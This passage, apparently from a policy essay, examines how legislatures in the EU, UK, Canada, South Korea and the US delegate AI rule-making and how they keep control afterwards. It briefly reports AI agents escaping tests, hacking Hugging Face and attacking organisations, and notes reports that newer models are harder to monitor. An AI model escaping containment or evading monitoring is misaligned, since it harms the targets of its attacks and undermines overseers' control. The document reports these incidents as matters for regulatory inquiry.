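Case law limits what bodies outside the EU institutions may do. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run the levy. The Court ruled against this arrangement. It held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, because wide discretion would let the outside body make the institution's policy choices.

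The Court was more lenient towards a public agency in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged a law that gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to restrict short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the law specified when ESMA could act, what it had to consider and whom it had to consult, and made the restrictions temporary. An EU agency with power to suspend an AI model would probably need similar limits.

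The AI Act mostly avoids this problem because the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The Office can therefore exercise more discretion than ESMA. It also works for political leaders who negotiate trade with Washington and want to attract AI companies to Europe.

### A threshold that can move both ways

Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks. The duties don't specify a particular test or score, so they should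 go out of date slowly.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend this threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms or hardware improve. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas officials under the FRONTIER Act could only raise theirs. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

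The invented hacking model from earlier, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would escape the FRONTIER Act but exceed the EU's threshold fivefold. If the computation needed for such a model started at 2 × 10^26 operations and halved every year, it would reach the EU's threshold after *t* years:

2 × 10^26 × 2^(−*t*) = 10^25, so *t* = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3

The Commission would therefore have more than four years to lower the threshold before such a model fell below it. But a low threshold covers many more harmless models.

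The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, restates how legislators control the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by three months. Either can also take the power away at any time. The Commission received the power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

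The European Parliament and the Council can accept or reject a delegated act but not rewrite it, and it takes effect after a waiting period if they do nothing. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about five flagship models during a three-month wait and ten during a six-month one. Parliament and the Council can shorten the wait if both say early that they won't object.

### Thirteen experts write a code

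The Act leaves the practical detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that 13 independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Drafting began with a large online meeting on 30 September 2024, and the code went through three public drafts.

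The experts finished the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. They had good reason not to take much longer, because Article 56 let the Commission impose common rules through an implementing act if no adequate code was ready by 2 August. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the code on 1 August, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

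Participation was broad but unequal. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, while most other participants had far less chance to speak. Developers had relevant knowledge to contribute, but they were also discussing rules for their own products.

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under it, each developer should write a safety framework, define levels of risk based largely on what its models can do, and decide in advance which levels it will accept. The developer must not release a model whose risk is unacceptable.

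This supplies the half of the hacking rule that the FRONTIER Act lacks, but it lets developers set their own limits. The AI Office can question those limits, though the code contains no number to compare them with.

Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

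A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act and prove in some other way that it does. Signing makes this easier, because the Commission then concentrates on whether the company is following the code. The code does not create a presumption of conformity, so authorities need not assume that a company following it has obeyed the law.

Originally, the Commission could have approved the code through an implementing act and given it "general validity" across the EU. Legislators removed that power in July 2026, reasoning that a document with such limited legal effect didn't need formal approval. The change keeps unelected experts from writing binding law, but it also removes the only procedure in which national governments could have voted on the text.

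In practice, the code already resembles law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's commitment on who manages risk inside a company as a court would interpret a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. It also applies general principles of EU law.

### The first four months of enforcement

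Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market, it has to wait until August 2027. It can now demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion, about five times the total of a year of daily fines for a single breach under the FRONTIER Act.

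The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It soon used those powers, however. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

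In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests over the summer. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

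*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission may find that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing, so lawyers doubted in October that it applied. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, legislators would probably have to amend the Act, because its scope is an essential element, which neither the code nor a delegated act can change.

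Staffing is another weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office but can't replace full-time investigators.

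In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and others said that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power was used and what tests found. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, so the complaint may be partly about timing.

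### Standards that missed their deadline

Harmonised standards have more legal force than the code. The Commission requests one from a European standards body, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the AI standards now in progress support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They will do little to support the hacking rule, but they show what can happen when a law depends on private committees finishing on time.

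In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had reported in 2024 that work was slower than expected because members often struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what they should cover.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package" of measures to speed up standards development (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Drafts that passed their first vote could skip the usual second one, and small groups of experts could finish some of the late texts. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, describes heated arguments about working methods and participation among the hundreds of experts involved. The measures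 save months by reducing consensus-building, which standards bodies give as the main reason to trust them.

If the standards are late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself in an implementing act. A committee of national officials votes on these specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. But the Commission would need people who could write detailed technical rules quickly. In July 2026, legislators listed common specifications among the things still missing.

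Instead, the EU postponed the duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify and delay parts of the Act. According to the law firm Garrigues, it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rule | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
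| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission's proposal would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards, with a final date in case the standards were never finished. By working faster or slower, a private committee could then have influenced when a law passed by Parliament and the Council took effect. Fixed dates remove that influence. But people who think a hiring system has treated them unfairly have to wait 16 months longer for these protections, mainly because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

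The remaining wait could also be difficult for companies. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expected the first standards in 2026, but companies get the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed each standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

### Who decides what is fair?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the main democratic objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in CEN and CENELEC, which had little experience of fundamental rights and where companies could take part much more easily than campaign groups. They also pointed out that Parliament has no binding veto over a harmonised standard. It can object, but the Commission decides how to respond.

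Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A system picks 90% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, so it selects 54 men and 36 women. The system would pass a standard that required similar selection rates among qualified applicants, but it would fail one that required similar rates among all applicants, because men are one and a half times as likely to be chosen. Choosing between the two standards means deciding which kind of equality the law should protect.

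In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt consider how the committees could handle such questions. If the committees answer the questions themselves, they make political choices in a technical forum that tends to exclude the public. If they record only what everyone already agrees on, they leave the hard choices to the companies that build and use the systems.

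Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer standards that require companies to run minimum tests and publish the results, so that people with a better claim to decide can use them to make the decision. In the hiring example, an employer, its workers and a regulator would see both figures. This is a good way to separate facts from values, though somebody still has to choose which figures companies must publish. It would work less well for hacking, because the people at risk have no local forum where they can accept or refuse a model.

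The objection is stronger because the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose from a Dublin youth centre whose floors and walls cracked because the stone beneath them swelled. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court ruled that it could do so, even though companies don't have to follow the standard, because of the presumption of conformity and the Commission's role in requesting and supervising the work.

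The Court went further in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). The nonprofit that won the American case about posting standards online and an Irish group had asked the Commission for four European standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, citing copyright. The Court overturned the refusal, holding that people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them and that this public interest outweighed the publishers' commercial interests. The ruling did not abolish copyright in the standards, but anyone who asks for a harmonised AI standard should now have a strong claim to see it.

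These rulings make the committees' position awkward, because *Meroni* bars private bodies from exercising wide discretion, and a committee that chose between the two measures of fairness would be doing something very similar in a text that counts as EU law. The usual reply is that the committee hasn't legally bound anyone, since companies can prove compliance in other ways. That is true for a large developer with a legal department, but a small company will usually follow the standard because proving compliance without it costs more and is riskier.

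The standards bodies have a fair reply to criticism about participation. CEN-CENELEC's statement promises "inclusive", high-quality standards, and an earlier article by Smith describes their AI committee as one of the largest and most diverse in memory. EU law also gives trade unions, consumer groups, environmental organisations and small businesses a way to take part in the work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) follows the drafting closely and publishes the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

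These European organisations can comment, but the national standards bodies vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the committee members it could identify came from companies or consultancies. A document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, records a complainant pressing the Commission about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. The Commission's review before citation is a more important safeguard, because it puts a public institution's name to the final text. But officials who have waited years for a standard will be reluctant to reject it over a disputed definition of fairness.

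### Speed and democratic control

| Layer | Time taken | Control by elected politicians |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | More than three years | Parliament and the Council vote on every word |
| Digital Omnibus | Eight months | The same |
| Delegated act changing the compute threshold | Three to six months for objections, plus drafting | Either Parliament or the Council can block it |
| Code of practice | Just over nine months | No vote; the Commission and the AI Board assess it |
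| Harmonised standards | More than three years and unfinished in mid-2026 | Parliament can object, but the Commission decides |

Of the layers that had to produce new technical rules, the code was by far the fastest. The experts wrote it quickly partly by leaving the hardest technical choices to developers, who can replace an outdated hacking test in their own frameworks without an amendment to the code. The standards committees had a harder job, because a company needs to know exactly what to do before it can claim a presumption of conformity. A delegated act could be faster than the code, but it is better suited to setting a number like 10^25 than a full set of testing methods.

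The Act and the Omnibus had the strongest democratic control. The Omnibus was also surprisingly quick, because postponing a date is easier than designing a test and the approaching deadline gave everyone a reason to agree. But legislators also wrote a new ban on AI-generated intimate images into the same law, so they can make a narrow, substantive rule in under a year when they agree on what to forbid.

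For frontier models, the European Union has the weakest control over one of the most important choices, which is how much risk is unacceptable. Parliament and the Council decided that developers must reduce systemic risk, and 13 experts decided that a developer must not release a model whose risk is unacceptable. The developer decides where that limit is, for example whether it is breaking into 40 of 100 simulated networks or 60. The AI Office can challenge the limit afterwards, if its 36 evaluators have time to examine it.

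## How can a legislature keep control after it has delegated?

EU legislators can block a delegated act but can't rewrite it, and most legislatures are in a similar position once they have delegated power. If an agency's hacking test turned out to be too weak, the legislature could overturn the test, cut the agency's budget, demand explanations or let the agency's powers expire. These tools work differently in a parliament, where the government usually has a majority, than in the US Congress, where the president's party often doesn't.

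### Skeleton bills and Henry VIII powers

British ministers make most regulations in documents called statutory instruments. A skeleton bill leaves nearly all its policy to these instruments. A skeleton version of the hacking rule might say only that a minister may make regulations about the safety of AI models. The minister would then decide which models to cover, how much risk to accept and what penalties to impose.

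A bill may also contain a Henry VIII power, which lets a minister amend or repeal an Act of Parliament by regulation. A narrow power could let the minister update a compute threshold in weeks, but a broad one could let them delete the duty to test.

Each Act specifies how Parliament will check the regulations made under it. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied* (2021) describes the main procedures.

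| Procedure | When the regulation becomes law | What Parliament can do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Usually as soon as the minister makes it | Either House can annul it, normally within 40 days |
| Draft affirmative | After both Houses approve it | Either House can refuse |
| Made affirmative | At once, in urgent cases | It lapses unless both Houses approve it, usually within 28 or 40 days |
| Enhanced | After Parliament has seen a draft | Suggest changes, then accept or reject the final version |

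With very few exceptions, Parliament can't change the text. If MPs liked the hacking test but thought a limit of 40 break-ins was too high, they would have to accept the limit or lose the test.

*Democracy Denied* and a companion report, the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat* (2021), warned that power had been moving from Parliament to ministers for years, and that Brexit and the pandemic had sped this up but not started it. Both committees accepted that Parliament can't debate every technical detail. They wanted bills to contain the main policy, ministers to use skeleton bills only in exceptional circumstances, and Parliament to examine regulations made under such bills more closely.

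Government lawyers told the committees that ministers sometimes need a bill before they have worked out the detail. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee replied that such a bill is premature. For AI, that is a fair reply if ministers have not decided how much risk the public should bear, but it is too strict if they have only left the safety tests open, because nobody can settle next year's tests now.

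### How rarely Parliament says no

The Lords Constitution Committee's 2018 report *The Legislative Process* says that the UK Parliament had rejected just 16 of more than 169,000 statutory instruments since 1950. This exaggerates Parliament's passivity, because only about 1,200 of the 3,000 or more instruments in a typical year went through any parliamentary procedure. Of those, Parliament rejected roughly one in 4,000. The Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* reports that MPs last annulled an instrument under the usual negative procedure in 1979.

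Few rejections could also mean that ministers fix problems beforehand. In 2018, committees began checking whether certain Brexit regulations needed a vote in both Houses, and by that November the government had not refused any of their requests. In evidence published by UK Parliament, ministers said they had accepted 14 of the delegated powers committee's 22 recommendations in full or in part. This kind of scrutiny depends on ministers being willing to listen, and Parliament has few other options if they aren't.

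In 2015 the House of Lords voted to delay regulations cutting tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes. The government eventually dropped the cuts, but it commissioned a review of the Lords' powers and warned that it might limit them if peers did this again. An unelected chamber is in a weak position to defeat regulations that elected MPs support.

The Constitution Committee did not propose letting Parliament amend regulations, though that would seem the obvious solution. Opponents fear that MPs would repeat their arguments over the original Act, losing the time that delegation was meant to save. England and Fox (2026) suggest a compromise in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*. A committee would sort regulations by importance, and MPs could approve a major one on condition that ministers made specified changes. For the hacking rule, MPs could approve the test if the minister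 lowered the limit from 40 to 30. A routine replacement test could go through quickly.

### Two British laws that left the detail for later

The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers rewrite much of the law on product safety and measurement by regulation. Ministers argued that they needed to respond quickly to new technology and tailor rules to different products. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill* (2024) rejected the argument that these reasons justified leaving almost all the substance to ministers.

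The government then made concessions, set out in the Department for Business and Trade's *Supplementary Memorandum concerning the Delegated Powers in the Bill*. It added a duty to consult, required more votes in Parliament and removed all but two of the Henry VIII powers. It also made clear that the bill covers software that is part of a product, which would include an AI system inside a toy.

Some of the new votes apply only the first time ministers use a power. The Constitution Committee had warned about this in 2018, because a later use might matter more than the first. Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2025) records that the delegated powers committee still considered the amended bill a skeleton. Popat, Dilworth and Maxwell point out in *A New Dawn* (2025) that the final Act lets ministers create criminal offences by regulation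 and consult whomever they consider appropriate. Ministers kept most of their power, although scrutiny had improved the procedure for using it.

In March 2026 ministers sought a similar power over AI. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, said that work with Ofcom, the communications regulator, had shown that the Online Safety Act dealt unevenly with chatbots. The government asked for power to amend any part of the Act by regulation, instead of writing the missing duties into a bill. Any amendment had to be connected with reducing harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit certain serious crimes.

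The government introduced the power in the Lords after MPs had finished their main work on the bill. England and Fox note that ministers could use it to create offences or to give themselves further powers. One critic in the debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026) called it "sweeping" and "open-ended", and said the progress report promised for December would protect nobody in the meantime. The power became law on 29 April.

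Ministers said that a companion power over children's access to online services would let them act within months rather than years. England and Fox answer that Parliament can pass a narrow bill in weeks, or even days. They add that courts can strike down regulations but not Acts of Parliament, so a lawsuit could cancel out the time saved. The timing of the government's work on the AI power supports their argument. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a seven-week consultation on chatbots in December, more than seven months after the power became law (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

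The companion law was better designed in one respect. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that ministers must use the power, report on progress within three months and put regulations before Parliament within a year.

A third power would come closer to the hacking rule. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a clause the government added to a cybersecurity bill in October. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

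### Canada's failed bill and South Korea's law

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act shows how a skeleton bill can cause delay as well as distrust. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of those systems to regulations, along with much of what companies had to do to reduce risk and how administrative fines worked.

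Civil-society groups, unions and academics objected that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing what it would cover. The Assembly of First Nations, which represents Indigenous communities, complained that the government had not consulted them. Technology companies also wanted a clearer definition. Critics were uneasy that the department promoting Canada's AI industry would also enforce the law.

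In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models. Members of Parliament were still examining the wider bill when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued (formally ended its session) on 6 January 2025, and the bill lapsed. A political crisis caused the prorogation, so the bill's design was not the only reason it failed. But the government had spent much of the preceding 31 months adding policy that it could have put in the bill from the start. It also expected to need about two years after the bill passed to write the first regulations.

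South Korea's AI Basic Act also delegates a lot, but it puts more of the structure in the statute. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify and reduce risks and be ready to respond to safety incidents. It leaves the compute threshold for these duties to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions. The decree also decides which foreign companies need a local representative, and it can add new fields to the Act's list of high-impact uses.

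The government could therefore lower the threshold by decree, without a new law from the Assembly, to cover the invented hacking model, which took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. South Korea's constitution limits such decrees to matters that a statute has delegated with a specific scope. An Assembly committee can review a decree and press for changes. The Assembly can't veto the decree, but it can always amend the Act.

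South Korea's National Assembly kept control of the penalty and capped it at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A fine that small would do little to deter a company with a product worth billions at stake. The country can update its threshold quickly, but only legislators can raise the maximum fine.

### Why one house of Congress can't cancel a rule

Congress once had a stronger tool than most parliaments. Many statutes contained a legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel an official's decision without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The immigration service had allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to stay in the country, but the House of Representatives voted to reverse the decision.

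The Court ruled seven to two for Chadha. It reasoned that the House had legislated by changing the legal rights of a person outside Congress. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto it. Congress therefore can't write an AI statute under which a hacking test takes effect unless the House or Senate objects, although the EU and the UK can use similar arrangements.

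Justice Byron White warned in his *Chadha* dissent that Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing over power with no check. Congress has since looked for checks that the ruling allows.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress use a faster procedure to pass a law overturning an agency rule. Senators can't filibuster such a law, so a simple majority is enough. But the president can veto it, and presidents rarely want to overturn their own officials' rules. The Act therefore works mainly when a new president and Congress can reject rules from the end of the previous administration. Congress overturned one rule in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021. It used the Act heavily again in 2025, after another change of president.

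An agency can't replace an overturned rule with one in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. In 2001, Congress overturned an OSHA standard on repetitive strain and similar injuries, and OSHA has never replaced it. If Congress overturned a hacking test for AI models because the agency chose a bad limit, the agency might not know how different the next test had to be.

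### Should Congress approve every major rule?

The REINS Act, a bill Republicans have introduced repeatedly since 2009, would reverse the default by letting a major rule take effect only if both houses approved it within 70 sitting days and the president signed the approval. The House has passed versions several times, including in 2023, but the bill has never become law.

The argument for the bill is that elected politicians would have to take responsibility for the most expensive rules, while agencies could still do the technical work. The bill also respects *Chadha*, since approval would be an ordinary law. If a hacking rule could hold back a product worth billions, a recorded vote would give the rule stronger democratic backing than any comment period. The vote would not protect the rule in court, though. Under the bill, approval would not add to the agency's legal authority, so developers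 could still argue that the agency never had the power to make the rule.

The main objection is that either house could block a rule by doing nothing. That would restore much of the effect of the one-house veto, without requiring legislators to vote or explain themselves. Agencies often issue dozens of major rules a year, and Congress already struggles to pass its budgets on time. If the House sat for 140 days a year, 70 sitting days would take about six months. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would release roughly ten flagship models in that time. The bill's emergency exception lasts only 90 days.

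The REINS procedure resembles Britain's affirmative procedure, but a British government usually controls the votes it needs, so approval is close to automatic. In a divided Congress, approval could become impossible. For AI, Congress could require a vote only on decisions about values. It would vote on how much risk the hacking rule allows and how the agency converts that into a pass mark. The agency could then replace tests without another vote, as long as the new ones didn't allow more risk.

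### Budgets, hearings and deadlines

Congress can also use spending bills, which a president can't easily veto. In the 1990s it repeatedly barred OSHA from spending money on its rule about repetitive strain injuries. Congress could stop a bad AI rule the same way. Budget cuts can't make an agency write a good rule, though, and they may drive away the staff who are able to write one.

Hearings make officials explain themselves in public. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators mostly wait for "fire alarms", meaning complaints from affected people, instead of monitoring agencies themselves. This saves effort and works when people know they have been harmed. Developers would complain at once about an overly strict hacking test, but an overly lenient one might not draw complaints until criminals had attacked a hospital. Even loud complaints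 may come too late. The government had already lifted its order against Anthropic's models when a House committee learned in July 2026 that other agencies had not reviewed the order.

Deadlines help when somebody can enforce them. US courts can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires, so a court could order the Under Secretary to issue overdue rules under the FRONTIER Act. But courts often give agencies more time, and they won't write the rule themselves. Congress has sometimes used a stronger method, which lawyers call a hammer. A 1984 hazardous waste law banned dumping certain wastes on land if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. This gave companies, as well as officials, a reason to want the standards finished.

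An AI statute could copy this by including a simple fallback test that applies until the agency issues its own. The fallback would go out of date, but that would give developers a reason to help the agency finish its test rather than delay it.

### Legislators need their own experts

These tools all depend on legislators knowing when to use them. Suppose an official tells a committee that the hacking rule is working because new models break into only 30 of 100 networks. A committee without technical staff would have to trust the agency or ask the companies, the two groups it is supposed to check.

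Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office produced about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when it cost roughly $20 million a year. The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work. Britain's Parliament has had its own science office since 1989, but the country's frontier AI testers work at AISI, part of a government department. MPs therefore learn about AISI's secret findings only if ministers share them.

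A legislature can check a regulator's work without duplicating it. Ten AI engineers could review a sample of the agency's tests, provided the statute gave them security clearances and access to unredacted results. If good engineers cost about $1 million a year each, as Thomas estimates, the team would cost half of what the Office of Technology Assessment did. Legislators also need information in time to use it. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee complained that ministers sometimes published assessments of regulations' effects too late to be useful, after Parliament had considered the regulations.

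### What citizens' assemblies have changed

Experts can tell legislators what a test measures, but not how much danger people are willing to accept. A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen members of the public, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. This can produce more considered answers than a poll, where many people are guessing about a subject they don't know well.

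In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, ran two citizens' juries on when AI decisions need an explanation. Jurors cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice than in medical diagnosis, where they put accuracy first. The regulator used the results in its 2020 guidance, which tells organisations to consider the setting when they explain a decision. The juries' effect was modest because the guidance isn't binding.

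In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited randomly selected people to an online assembly about false information and AI-generated scams, and about 450 took part. Participants supported stricter duties for online platforms. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required platforms to verify advertisers and could make them liable for losses from scam advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, credits the assembly with building agreement, but the law was already popular and might have passed without it.

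Belgium assembled 60 randomly chosen residents in early 2024 to discuss Europe's approach to AI. Their recommendations reached political leaders as the EU was completing the AI Act, too late to change its main provisions. An assembly on how much hacking risk is acceptable would have more influence if legislators had to respond to it before a scheduled vote.

### A power that expires after three years

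A sunset clause ends a law or power on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. If renewals are too frequent, they can become routine. The UK Parliament's *Sixth Report* describes a British scheme to lower energy bills that needs new regulations every six months, even though the government plans to keep it until 2028/29.

A missed renewal can do more damage. American rules on protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend them, but one senator objected to passing the extension without debate. The lapse ended inspectors' power to enforce security plans at thousands of chemical facilities.

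Suppose Congress lets an agency write the hacking rule for three years. The three-year period should start when the first rule takes effect. A typical contested regulation takes about four years to write, so if the period started on enactment, it could expire before the agency had finished. After the three years, the power would end in stages.

| Months after the first rule takes effect | What happens |
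|---|---|
| 24 | Congress's own experts and a citizens' assembly report on the rule |
| 30 | Both houses must vote on renewal, with no filibuster |
| 36 | Without renewal, the agency loses its power to write new rules |
| 48 | Without renewal, the existing rules expire too |

A sunset clause would give Congress a regular chance to correct the delegation, using evidence from several years of testing. Congress could narrow the agency's powers, raise its budget or change the acceptable level of risk. The agency would lose its power if either house refused to renew it. Taking back a permanent power could require two-thirds of each house, because the president can veto the repeal.

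This also creates a danger, because people who oppose any regulation could block renewal in one house and wait for the power to lapse. If each renewal had a 15% chance of failing, independently of the others, the power would have a 48% chance of lapsing at least once in four renewals (1 − 0.85^4). A guaranteed vote would prevent one senator from causing a lapse, but the power could still lapse if two hostile parties couldn't agree.

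The extra year gives Congress time to repair a lapse, and freezing the rules may encourage it to do so. An outdated hacking test would block every release, so developers would also press for renewal. They would be happy, however, to keep an outdated test of safeguards. The rules should therefore always include a test of what a model can do, so that a deadlock in Congress hurts developers too.
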